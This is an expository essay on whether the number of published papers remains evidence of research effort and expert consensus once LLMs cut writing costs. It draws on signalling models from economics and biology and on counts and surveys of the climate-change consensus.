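# The volume of published literature as a costly signal of research effort

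## Why would anyone take the number of papers as evidence?

People who lack the training to judge scientific papers often judge a claim by how many papers support it, how often other researchers cite those papers, and whether review articles reach the same conclusion. AI systems that answer questions by searching for papers can do much the same. This habit relies on papers being hard to produce. A paper used to take months of skilled work, so a large number of papers suggested that many competent people had found a claim worth the trouble. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, code and analyses on request, can now produce something that looks like a paper with a small fraction of that effort. It is therefore unclear what an outsider can still infer from a large number of papers.

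Suppose a town councillor has to vote on restricting a pesticide, and her decision depends on whether it harms bees at ordinary field doses. She finds 200 papers that report harm and 10 that report none. She has no training in toxicology and the vote is next week, so she can't judge whether any particular paper's methods are sound. Most people in her place would believe the 200 papers that report harm.

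A councillor who must choose between rival experts faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another when time, cost or ability prevents her from becoming an expert before she must decide. Much of what experts say to support their views is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can neither check the premises nor tell how strongly they support the conclusion. The councillor may understand the sentence "the sample was too small" but have no idea whether it is true.

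Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can still use to judge between rival experts: how the rivals argue, how many other experts agree with each, how third parties (such as universities that grant degrees) rate them, what interests they have in the matter, and how often they have been right before. People can easily substitute a paper count for the number of agreeing experts, and the words "peer reviewed" for a third party's rating.

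Some software now counts the studies that support each answer to a question, and a user can read the results without knowing the subject or any statistics. SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, describes one such tool, the Consensus Meter, which sorts the studies from a literature search by the answer they give. On whether chess training improves children's academic performance, the meter showed 7 studies for "yes", 2 for "possibly", 4 with mixed results and 4 for "no". A user can also look up the average age, journal rank and citation count of the papers behind an answer, which SMU Libraries treats as proxies for quality.

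### From papers to experts

Getting from the 200 papers to a belief about bees takes several inferences. Many papers suggest a lot of research effort, since somebody had to run the trials, analyse the results and write them up. That effort suggests that many qualified people thought the claim worth backing, because they could have worked on something else. If many qualified people back a claim and few oppose it, the experts as a group probably agree on it. The councillor then infers, perhaps without noticing, that what the experts agree on is true.

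Any of these inferences can fail while the others hold. One busy laboratory may have written 40 of the 200 papers, in which case the effort is real but fewer people contributed to it. Funding can also determine which conclusions are published. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A count of papers on those drugs would partly have reflected who funded the research.

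### How a paper comes to be counted

The items in a literature search have usually been checked to different degrees. A researcher may post a manuscript as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review or without it. Moderators at arXiv, the large preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, screen submissions but do not referee them.

The researcher then submits the manuscript to a journal. The editor can reject it at once (a desk rejection) or send it to referees, other researchers in the field who read it, usually without pay, and advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. In *AI-Augmented Research*, an economic model of authors and readers with limited time, Kuhle (2026) adds the possibility that the editor accepts the manuscript on the strength of the author's reputation, with lighter review or none. A manuscript that one journal rejects can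 go to another, so a rejection seldom keeps it out of the literature for good.

After publication, databases index the paper and later authors may cite it. Some of the citing papers are review articles, which summarise the research on a topic instead of reporting new findings. Smyth and Cunningham (2025) note in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* that review articles have traditionally had a high status and can attract significantly more citations than original research papers.

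The councillor's total of 200 may count the same work more than once. A search can return both a preprint and its journal version. A review article adds one to the total even though it rests on papers already counted. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) point out in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* that arXiv itself lists some manuscripts under several fields, so adding up the lists counts those manuscripts repeatedly.

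### Counts, consensus and truth

A literature count is the number or share of published papers, citations or reviews that support a claim. Expert consensus is broad agreement among the people qualified to judge the question. The two can differ even when every paper is honest. An author who publishes ten papers counts ten times as much as an author who publishes one. Old papers are still counted after the researchers who wrote them change their minds. Hardly anyone writes a paper to argue for a settled claim, so even when experts agree almost unanimously, few papers may say so explicitly.

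Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, give two of these difficulties as reasons for asking scientists directly. The exact statement being studied may not appear in any paper, and a literature that spans several years does not show what scientists think now. In June 2023 they asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries about a single statement, that science has established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third (6,807) answered. Each invitation carried a token that allowed only one vote, a limit that a literature count cannot enforce.

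Surveys also raise the problem of deciding who counts as an expert. Physicists and earth scientists received the COVID-19 question along with biologists and health scientists. Vickers and colleagues defend surveying so broadly because a narrow panel of specialists can be very small and may turn into an echo chamber, and because earlier appeals to "true experts" have excluded important voices. A reader who wants to know what virologists think would still prefer to see the virologists' answers separately, and the method allows that breakdown.

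Experts can agree and still be wrong. Goldman describes biases that can affect a whole discipline, such as a habit of overstating results to win funding. An outsider will find these very hard to detect because every expert she might consult shares them. The number of experts on each side also does not settle a dispute by itself. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, Goldman would not advise a novice to side with the creationists, given what is known about how each group forms its beliefs.

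### When a count is evidence

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how much an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the councillor starts at even odds, and a literature as lopsided as 200 papers to 10 would arise with probability 0.6 if the pesticide harms bees and 0.1 if it does not. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so her odds go from 1:1 to 6:1, and her confidence that the pesticide does harm rises from 50% to about 86%. Now suppose somebody could fill the databases with papers on either side at will, so that the same 200-to-10 split would arise with probability 0.6 whether or not the pesticide harms bees. The ratio is then 1, and she should stay at 50%.

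Goldman uses this ratio to work out what a second opinion is worth. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio of their joint agreement is the product of two terms:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right, because 0.8 / 0.8 is also 1. Y's opinion adds something only if Y had some chance of noticing an error that X missed, either by running a separate experiment or by critically examining X's reasons before agreeing. Likewise, two hundred papers that all rely on one flawed dataset provide little more evidence than the first of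 them. A paper adds weight if it is independent, meaning that it rests on its own data, analysis or reasoning and so does not share the other papers' errors.

*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman in *Episteme*, disputes the general lesson. It grants that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions which depend on one another can sometimes add evidence and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds wherever the second bracket equals 1. It is less clear that it equals 1 for real followers, since people who choose their leaders with some skill will more often follow one who is right.

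Goldman thinks a novice may be justified in going by the numbers when nearly all the other experts side with one of two rivals, provided that each expert is somewhat better than chance and that they reached their views at least partly independently. He has doubts about the more common case, in which the two camps are closer in size. A split of 200 to 10 puts 95% on one side, so if papers stood for experts, and the experts were reasonably independent, the councillor's instinct would be defensible.

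### The argument in four premises

The case against counting papers in the age of generative AI can be set out as follows.

1. Outsiders cannot judge the content of research directly.
2. A paper used to cost more to produce than most people without real research behind them would pay.
3. The number of papers therefore tracked competent effort and, through it, expert opinion.
4. Generative AI removes much of the cost but leaves the count looking the same.

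If all four hold, the likelihood ratio of a large literature moves towards 1, and an outsider who still relies on the number of papers gives it too much weight.

The premises come from several authors, most of whom write about journals and editors rather than the public. Nee and colleagues come closest to describing publication as a costly signal. They use "gold rush" for the rapid growth of mathematical and computational papers as production gets easier. In their account, publishing developed when a coherent manuscript took a lot of work to prepare, and that work gave "a weak signal of effort and selectivity". The signal erodes, they argue, as drafting, coding and summarizing literature become easier. They call the signal weak even for a single manuscript, and they don't discuss what a large number of manuscripts shows about expert opinion.

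Cameron Neylon's earlier essay *Costly signalling in scholarly communications* applies to scholarship the idea that a display is convincing because it is costly. The idea comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who explained the peacock's tail as a display that only a healthy bird can sustain. Neylon suggests that researchers submit to peer review to signal that their work is in some sense honest, and that funders and universities look for such signals because nobody has the resources to assess all research in detail. On that view, the institutions that pay for science face the same outsider's problem as the councillor. Neylon also asks whether rising fraud among retracted papers means that somebody has learned to fake the signal. Vines and Kaube, writing for the publishing blog *The Scholarly Kitchen*, apply the same biology to research integrity, but they look for costly signals in the work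 around a manuscript: shared raw data, published code, study plans registered in advance, and talks that expose the results to criticism.

Economists have given the argument a more exact form. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, builds on Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, with a journal editor as the outsider. Researchers know how good their projects are, but the editor can see only how ambitious each submission is. Ambitious work takes effort, which discourages weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones, and this deterrent weakens when papers take less effort to produce. Fourie (2026), in *Messy Research, Certification and the Monetization of Science*, makes a similar point about presentation. Polish "loses information" because AI reduces the effort needed to produce a polished manuscript faster than the effort needed to judge whether the contribution is valuable.

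*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a system that shows how much faster papers can be produced than checked. In one public deployment, the Fully Automated Research System reportedly produced 166 complete papers on 67 topics in AI and machine learning. It also kept its code, logs and results, so others can in principle check the work, but somebody still has to do it.

Among these authors, Kuhle comes closest to the councillor's case. His model includes readers who give up on individual papers and ask an AI for the majority answer of the literature, which amounts to counting papers. A careful paper in the model requires both writing and independent work. An author who adopts an AI's answer only has to do the writing, which is the only part that AI makes easier. The majority answer counts both kinds of paper equally.

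## When does a cost make a signal believable?

The councillor learns something from a costly signal only if authors with real research find it worth sending and authors without it do not. Economists call this outcome separation. Suppose instead that a paper took 1,000 hours to produce whether or not its author had done any research, and that the reward for publishing was the same in both cases. Either both kinds of author would publish or neither would, and the councillor could not tell them apart. Economists call this pooling.

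### Spence's job market

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. The employer can see their education, and applicants can get more of it by spending time, effort and money. Spence's "critical assumption" is that education costs less for more productive people. Without that difference, everyone would respond to the offered wages in the same way, and the employer could not use education to tell applicants apart.

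In Spence's numerical example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer, and y units of education cost them y. More productive workers are worth 2, and the same education costs them y/2. Education doesn't change anyone's productivity. The employer offers a wage of 2 to applicants with at least R units of education and a wage of 1 to the rest. The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − R, and the more productive workers get R units if 2 − R/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when R is between 1 and 2. At R = 1.5, the education needed to earn the extra wage of 1 costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75. Only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer judges every applicant correctly.

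Raising the education requirement R within that range does not help the employer. The more productive workers study longer at R = 1.9 than at R = 1.1, but the employer can't distinguish them from the others any better. Spence also describes equilibria in which everyone acquires the same education because the employer would assume anyone without it is less productive. All the workers then bear the cost of education, though it doesn't help the employer tell them apart.

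The same example shows what happens when education gets cheaper. Let a unit of it cost w for the less productive group and s for the more productive group. Separation then requires

1/w < R < 1/s

Suppose a new technology cuts both costs to a fifth, from 1 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.1. The employer can still separate the groups, but only by demanding between 5 and 10 units. If the employer still asks for 1.5, both groups will meet the requirement. If the technology instead lowers the cost to 0.2 for everyone, no requirement can separate them. Lower costs can therefore spoil a signal because observers keep an outdated standard or because able senders lose their cost advantage, and LLMs could cause both problems for scientific papers.

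Spence's employer eventually sees how productive each worker is, and he can change his wage offers if education has stopped predicting it. The councillor may never learn whether the pesticide would have harmed the bees, so she has little chance to notice that counting papers has stopped working. But reputation can help her more than it helps the employer. Spence limits his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Researchers publish for decades under their own names, and concern for their reputation can keep them honest where the cost of a single paper would not.

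### Why honest signals can be cheap

In Zahavi's account of the peacock's tail, the cost itself makes the signal honest. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) trace how this idea became biologists' usual explanation of honest signals, and argue that it is wrong. Zahavi first argued in 1975 that the tail was a test of survival, and later added that signals are honest because they are wasteful. Richard Dawkins objected that, by this logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. Three early attempts to model the 1975 argument also failed to support it.

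Alan Grafen's 1990 models persuaded most biologists that Zahavi was right after all. Grafen showed that honest signals can evolve if a low-quality male loses more in survival or reproduction than a high-quality male does for the same increase in display. This is close to Spence's assumption that education costs more for less productive workers. Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's models support a hypothesis Zahavi added in 1977, not his 1975 argument. Under the 1977 hypothesis, each male invests as much in his display as his condition makes worthwhile, and waste does not help keep his signal honest.

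According to Penn and Számadó, later theoretical work showed that the costs honest senders bear are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. They are not sufficient because everyone may bear the same cost, as Spence's pooled workers do, and the employer still learns nothing. They are unnecessary when something else deters lying. An applicant can state her degree on a form at no cost, and the employer can believe her if one call to the university would expose a lie and lose her the job. As long as that prospect deters her from lying, she never bears the cost.

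Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, found a related weakness in the theory of begging chicks. Earlier models predicted that begging must carry one particular cost to be honest, but this holds only if the cost does not depend on the chick's condition. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes an experiment on the same dispute with human participants. It tested whether costs to high-quality senders are enough to make communication honest, or whether honesty requires trade-offs that differ between high- and low-quality senders. The title indicates that the experimenters favoured the second hypothesis.

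The biologists' objection weakens the inference that papers are now uninformative because they take little effort to produce. A paper that took almost no effort can deserve belief if readers can check it and the author loses something when a check fails. But somebody has to do the checking. If checkers examine one paper in ten and always recognise a false one, the penalty has to be about ten times what an author gains from a false paper to deter false papers. If the number of papers then grows twentyfold and the checkers have no more time, they examine one in 200, and the penalty has to be about 200 times the gain.

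### How a submission cost sorts papers

*Honest signaling in academic publishing* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2021) applies signalling theory to a scientist who must choose between a high-ranking and a low-ranking journal. Only the scientist knows at submission whether the paper is good or weak. Publication is worth B in the high-ranking journal and b in the low-ranking one, where B is larger. The high-ranking journal accepts a good paper with probability P_h and a weak paper with the lower probability P_l. A rejected paper goes to the low-ranking journal, which accepts everything.

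If submission is free, a scientist who tries the high-ranking journal first gets B with probability P and b otherwise. Going straight to the low-ranking journal yields b for certain. The expected gain from trying is therefore P(B − b), which is positive for any paper with some chance of acceptance, so scientists send everything to the high-ranking journal. Now let each submission there cost C. Trying pays only if P(B − b) is greater than C. Good papers go to the high-ranking journal, and weak papers do not, when

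P_h(B − b) > C > P_l(B − b)

Suppose publication is worth B = 10 in the high-ranking journal and b = 2 in the lower-ranking one, and the high-ranking journal accepts good papers with probability P_h = 0.5 and weak ones with probability P_l = 0.1. The difference between the journals is worth 8, so the expected gain from submitting to the high-ranking journal, before the cost C, is 4 for a good paper and 0.8 for a weak one. If C is between 0.8 and 4, only good papers are worth submitting there. At C = 2, for example, submitting a good paper yields a net gain of 2, while submitting a weak one yields a loss of 1.2. If C falls to 0.5, submitting a weak paper yields a net gain of 0.3, so submission no longer distinguishes good papers from weak ones. It doesn't distinguish them above C = 4 either, because nobody submits to the high-ranking journal.

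Suppose scientists have written 20 good papers and 80 weak ones. At C = 2, the high-ranking journal receives only the good papers and publishes 10 of them. At C = 0.5, it receives all 100 and publishes 10 good papers and 8 weak ones. Publication there is still evidence of quality, because the journal accepts good papers at five times the rate of weak ones. But readers can rely only on the journal's screening, whereas at C = 2 scientists also held back their weak papers.

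In this version of the model, good and weak papers cost the same to submit, but the cost can still separate them because submitting a good paper brings a greater benefit. Tiokhin explains this in a blog post, also called *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, using two chicks, one starving and one only a little hungry. The starving chick gains more from being fed, so if begging is tiring enough, only that chick will find it worthwhile.

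The cost C of submitting a paper includes things like writing a cover letter, meeting the journal's formatting rules, waiting for a decision or paying a fee. LLMs can shorten the first two. Separation can also end while C stays at 2. If the prize for a high-ranking publication grows to B = 30, the expected gain for a weak paper rises to 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, which exceeds C, so submitting it becomes worthwhile. The same happens if better prose helps weak papers past the referees, raising P_l to 0.3 and the gain to 2.4. If the journal could not distinguish good papers from weak ones at all, no value of C would separate them.

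### Other ways to discourage weak submissions

Tiokhin and colleagues also consider the case in which weak papers cost more to submit, for example because it is harder to present poor work as compelling research. If a weak paper costs k times as much to submit as a good one, separation requires

P_h(B − b) > C_h > P_l(B − b)/k

where C_h is the cost for a good paper. With k = 4 and the numbers above, C_h can be as low as 0.2. A cost of 0.5 for good papers, which was too low before, now works because weak papers cost 2. An LLM that makes poor work easy to present pushes k back towards 1 and removes this protection.

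Another possibility is a cost of resubmitting a rejected paper, c_r. It falls mostly on weak papers, because the high-ranking journal rejects them more often. The condition becomes

P_h > (C + c_r)/(B − b + c_r) > P_l

Even if the first submission is free, c_r = 1 makes the middle term 1/9, or about 0.11, just above 0.1. Journals could create such a cost by publishing their reviews of rejected papers, so that the next journal could see a bad review.

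A rule that allowed each paper only one submission would need no cost. An author who tried the high-ranking journal and failed would forgo b, so separation requires B × P_h > b > B × P_l. The same numbers satisfy this condition, since 5 > 2 > 1. But journals would never publish some papers under this rule, although authors could still post them as preprints.

Scrutiny after publication can also help. If other researchers preferentially repeat the studies in high-ranking journals, a weak paper there is worth less to its author because it is more likely to embarrass them. Journals can also ban authors they catch in misconduct. For cases where nobody can detect an individual false signal, Tiokhin and colleagues point to earlier work in which receivers watch how often each sender signals and stop dealing with those who signal too often. A literature count does nearly the opposite, because it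 gives the most weight to the most prolific author.

Tiokhin and colleagues leave open whether submission costs benefit science. A cost high enough to produce separation can leave everyone worse off than pooling would. Rich laboratories can also pay more easily than lone researchers, so they may send weak work to high-ranking journals anyway. Lowering the cost is also risky, because a journal that receives more weak papers may reject more papers overall, including good ones.

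The model poses a further difficulty for the councillor, who counts papers, because its low-ranking journal accepts whatever it receives. All 100 papers therefore end up in the database whether C is 2 or 0.5. The cost affects only which journal publishes them, so it helps only readers who look at the journal's name. The total would change only if b stood for the payoff from leaving a paper unpublished, a reading that Tiokhin and colleagues also allow.

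### A worked example with paper counts

The number of papers published on a question depends directly on how many hours each paper takes to produce. In a hypothetical example, 100 researchers have 1,000 hours each, and their work supports the claim that a pesticide harms bees. Each paper takes them 400 hours of research and 100 hours of writing, so each researcher completes two and the group publishes 200. Five advocates who deny the claim have 2,000 hours each. They skip the research and spend 100 hours writing each paper, so they publish 100 in total.

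Now suppose writing takes 5 hours. A real paper takes 405 hours, and the researchers publish about 247. The advocates' imitation cost, the time needed to produce something that looks like a research paper without doing the research, falls from 100 hours to 5, and they publish 2,000.

| Hours of research per real paper | Hours of writing per paper | Researchers' papers | Advocates' papers | Researchers' share |
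|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| 400 | 5 | 247 | 2,000 | 11% |
| 40 | 5 | 2,222 | 2,000 | 53% |
| 20 | 5 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 67% |

The researchers make up 95% of the people involved in every row. Even at the original writing time, the number of papers understated how far they agreed, because advocates who skipped the research could publish more per hour. When only writing gets faster, the researchers can never publish more than 250 papers, because each paper still takes 400 hours of research, but the advocates have no such limit.

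The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on AI speeding up writing more than research. If research time also falls by a factor of 10, the researchers regain a slight majority, and if it falls by a factor of 20, as writing time does, their share returns to 67%. A twentyfold reduction is hard to imagine for laboratory work or field trials with bees, because the experiments themselves take time. It is more plausible in subjects where research is mostly computation.

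Journals would also reject many of the advocates' papers. If journals accepted half of the real papers and a tenth of the others, and rejected papers disappeared, the count would go from 100 against 10 to about 123 against 200. Review would protect the majority for a while, but not against a twentyfold increase. In practice it would protect the majority less, since authors can send rejected papers elsewhere.

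The number of advocates might also grow. Someone who values a favourable paper at 50 hours of work would not write one that took 100 hours, but would write one that took 5. Spence's condition applies here too, because the work required used to keep such people out and no longer does. A reader could still correct for them if she knew how many people had written the papers on each side, but she can't learn this from the total number of papers.

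### Can strong authors stay ahead?

Economists who model signalling with AI disagree about whether able people can still distinguish themselves. In *The End of the World as We Know It?*, Vranceanu (2026) treats publication in elite journals as a signal of research ability in Spence's sense. Vranceanu argues that LLMs may weaken this signal by narrowing productivity differences between scholars. Strong scholars may respond by publishing too much, and the extra submissions may congest the elite journals.

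Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, are more optimistic about the signal. Workers in their model submit output to employers, and more able workers produce more with the same effort. An AI industry sells output that employers cannot distinguish from a worker's own. As long as workers can buy this output but cannot sell their own on the side, there is always an equilibrium in which employers identify everyone's ability correctly.

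In that equilibrium, weaker workers buy some or all of what they submit, so the strongest workers have to submit more to stay ahead. The strongest workers buy nothing and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than they did before it existed. But when workers can also sell their output and AI is abundant, what a worker submits no longer depends on how hard she works.

In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), senders have either high or low ability. AI saves the low-ability senders more effort, which narrows the difference between the groups but doesn't eliminate it. Separation can survive if high-ability senders produce enough extra output. Pooling can also survive if standing out would take them more effort than the recognition is worth. Over some range, a weak applicant with AI can improve a cover letter with less effort than a strong applicant without it, so a slightly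 better letter is weak evidence of ability.

Spence's numbers illustrate these predictions. A unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 0.5. The more productive workers need just over 1 unit to set themselves apart, so they spend about 0.5 to gain an extra wage of 1. If both costs fall to a fifth, they need just over 5 units, about five times as many, and still spend about 0.5. If the costs fall to 0.2 and 0.18 instead, they need the same 5 units but spend about 0.9, nearly all of the extra wage. If the costs are equal, education can't separate the two groups.

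Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, prove more generally that, in separating equilibria and under a standard assumption about costs, making a signal easier for everyone does not change the share of the gain that senders spend on signalling. In their main case this share is β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived ability and σ measures how quickly the cost of signalling falls as ability rises. Senders spend half of their gain if both equal 1, and 80% if σ falls to 0.25 while β stays at 1.

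Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of their advantage able people keep. In Vaccari's model they keep some of it even when AI is cheap, because senders still have to edit and check its output, which takes able senders less effort. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, workers can submit bought output without any effort. As the price of that output approaches zero, the workers' own effort collapses and no one benefits from separating. Scientific papers probably resemble Vaccari's case where referees read closely enough to notice bad editing, and Cetemen and Ozdenoren's case where nobody does.

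Strong senders also need room to produce more than weak ones. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, workers can submit any amount, and the volume grows without bound as AI gets cheaper. But a scholar who wants more papers in elite journals faces the congestion that Vranceanu describes, and a label such as "peer reviewed" has no higher grade. Spence noted a similar problem in his education example. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish the more productive workers and three would cost them more than they gained.

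In Vaccari's model, the result also depends on who sells the AI. When companies offer the same existing technology, competition lowers the price to the cost of computing, and senders' signals fully reveal their ability. A single provider can sometimes earn more by helping low-ability senders imitate high-ability ones, which conceals ability. Employers can make imitation harder by requiring more evidence that AI is less able to replace, such as a supervised work trial. But this can leave employers knowing less, because the provider may respond by switching from high-ability customers to low-ability ones.

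In both papers, observers know how strong and weak senders behave and interpret each submission accordingly. Employers seem able to adjust to some extent. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite an estimate by Cui and colleagues that the link between a cover letter's quality and the chance of a callback weakened by half after an AI writing tool was introduced, while employers gave more weight to work histories. The councillor sees far fewer results of her decisions than an employer who hires regularly, and nobody tells her what a strong researcher's output now looks like.

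Even if each author's output showed whether they were a strong or weak researcher, that would not make a literature count reliable. An employer assesses each person separately, whereas a literature count adds everyone's papers together. Suppose five strong researchers on one side of a question publish 12 papers each, and ten weak ones on the other side publish 8 each with the help of AI. An observer who knows the new standard can identify all fifteen correctly from their individual output. The councillor sees only the totals, which are 60 papers on one side and 80 on the other.

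## Did paper counts match expert opinion before generative AI?

Testing whether paper counts matched expert opinion before generative AI requires a question on which researchers have both counted the papers and surveyed the experts. They have done this most thoroughly for the claim that humans are causing global warming.

### Counting climate abstracts

The historian Naomi Oreskes published the first well-known count in 2004. She read 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 that a journal database listed under "global climate change". About 75% explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans are changing the climate. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. None of the 928 disagreed. *Science* first printed her search phrase as "climate change", and *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) restored the word "global". Without that word, the same database returns several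 times as many papers.

*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) is the source of the often-quoted figure of 97%. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against mainstream climate science, rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated each abstract, seeing only the title and the abstract itself. Their first ratings of whether an abstract endorsed human causation of global warming differed in 33% of cases. They settled about half of these disagreements by discussing them, and a third person decided the rest. Two-thirds of the abstracts took no position. Of the 4,014 that took one, 97.1% endorsed human causation.

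Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for papers published from 2012 to 2020. They dropped the word "global" from the search, which gave them 88,125 papers, and rated a random 3,000. After removing 282 that were not about climate, they found four sceptical papers among 2,718. They also searched the full set for words typical of sceptical papers, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and read the 1,000 highest-scoring abstracts. This brought the total to 31 sceptical papers.

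The result of each count depends on what the counter does with the abstracts that take no position.

| Count | Abstracts | No position | Endorsing, share of all | Endorsing, share of those with a position | Not dissenting, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 | 25% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Cook and colleagues | 11,944 | 66% | 33% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| Lynas and colleagues | 2,718 | 69% | 31% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

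Oreskes counted far fewer abstracts as neutral because she assumed that anyone writing about the impacts of climate change, or about cutting emissions, accepted that humans cause it. When Cook's team rated 894 abstracts from the same search and years, they also found no rejections, but they classed only 28% as endorsements.

Lynas and colleagues favour counting neutral papers as agreement. They think it very unlikely that researchers who doubted human causation would keep publishing studies of the impacts without ever raising the question. They also cite James Powell's argument that a method which excludes neutral papers would find no consensus on plate tectonics, because hardly any geologists explicitly affirm it. But papers also take no position on questions that nobody has investigated. A reader can treat silence as agreement only if she already has some reason to think the question is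 settled, which is what she was using the count to find out.

To better interpret the neutral abstracts, Cook's team emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers. Of these, 1,200 (14%) replied with full ratings. Where the abstract took no position, the authors classed the whole paper as an endorsement 54% of the time. Among the self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed human causation. Because so few authors replied, the agreement between the self-ratings and the abstract ratings is reassuring but not conclusive.

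### Tol's objections

The economist Richard Tol attacked the 97% figure in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014). He writes that he has "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct", but argues that Cook's team failed to demonstrate it.

Some of Tol's objections concern the sample and the raters. Requiring the word "global" excluded about 75% of the papers on climate change, and the remaining papers were not typical of the rest, although Tol could not say which way this biased the result. Twelve volunteers did nearly all the rating, averaging 1,922 abstracts each, and may have tired. The team did not release data showing who rated what. Tol also estimated that about 7% of the final ratings were wrong and that correcting them would reduce the consensus to 91%.

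Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, traced the 91% to a mistake in Tol's correction. Tol had assumed that rating errors followed the same pattern across the whole scale. This turned about 300 neutral abstracts into rejections, although the raters had found only 78 rejections in total. When raters disagreed about a neutral abstract, it ended up as a rejection in 1.8% of cases. When the correction used the observed pattern of errors, the consensus stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1%.

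The count by Lynas and colleagues partly answers the objection about the search phrase. Tol was right that the phrase mattered, because a search that required "global" would have missed most of the sceptical papers they found. But their wider search still found very few sceptical papers.

Tol's objection about relevance is harder to dismiss, and the reply does not discuss it. Most papers in the sample were about climate policy or the impacts of climate change. Someone who writes about carbon taxes is an expert on taxes, and her opinion on what warms the planet is weak evidence. Researchers who believe in human-caused warming are also more likely to study its effects, so the sample partly selects for agreement. Among the papers on methods and ancient climates, which bear more closely on the causes, Tol calculates a consensus of 93% to 94%. After also allowing for misclassified papers, he puts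 dissent at up to 10%.

The statement the papers supported was also fairly weak. Of the 3,896 endorsing abstracts, only 64 said explicitly that humans are the main cause of recent warming, while the raters judged that 2,910 implied a human role. Tol's *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) asks for more detail on how the team kept its raters independent, and says that clarifying such matters would establish the study as "our best estimate of the consensus".

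An earlier critic, Benny Peiser, claimed that several abstracts from the period Oreskes studied rejected the idea that humans cause global warming. According to Skeptical Science, he retracted the criticism after others found that the papers endorsed the consensus or were reviews without new research.

### Asking the scientists

Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman surveyed earth scientists in 2009 and found that about 80% thought humans were warming the planet. Among the 77 who were climatologists and actively published on climate, the figure was 97.4%. Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey ten years later in *Consensus revisited* (2021). Of the 10,929 geoscientists they invited, 2,780 replied. Agreement ranged from 91% to 100% and generally rose with expertise. It was 98.7% among the 153 people whose climate expertise they had confirmed independently, and 100% among those who had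 published at least 20 papers on climate change in five years.

These figures are close to the counts of abstracts, but the two methods are not fully independent. John Cook worked on both the 2013 count and the 2021 survey. More importantly, the surveys identify experts partly by their publications, so both methods give most weight to people who publish on climate. This is not a drawback for a reader who wants to know what those people think.

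Whether paper counts matched expert opinion in 2009 depended on who counted as an expert. Cook reports in Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* that only 47% of economic geologists and 64% of meteorologists then accepted human-caused warming. Ten years later, 84% and 91% did. A count of climate papers would have missed most of this change, since economic geologists seldom write them.

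The wording of the question also affects the match. In 2012, Bart Verheggen and others asked scientists whether greenhouse gases had caused more than half of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, and about 90% of those with more than ten climate papers agreed. This claim is stronger than the one most abstracts in Cook's sample supported, and fewer people agreed with it.

A badly run survey can be less accurate than a count of papers. Surveys by Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch found agreement of only 40% in 1996 and 53% in 2003. According to RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists, some of their questions could be read in very different ways, and somebody once sent the website and password of a survey to a mailing list of climate sceptics. For climate, counts and careful surveys of publishing specialists agree to within several percentage points, and the differences between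 surveys are at least as large.

### Honest papers can still give a wrong total

Prolific authors had little effect on Cook's count. The 3,896 endorsing papers averaged 3.4 authors each and had 10,188 different authors in total, or about 1.3 papers per person. The 78 rejecting papers averaged 2.0 authors each and had 124 different authors, also about 1.3 papers per person. Counting people instead of papers raised the consensus only from 97.1% to 98.4%. In a literature of 30 papers, one busy laboratory could make a much bigger difference.

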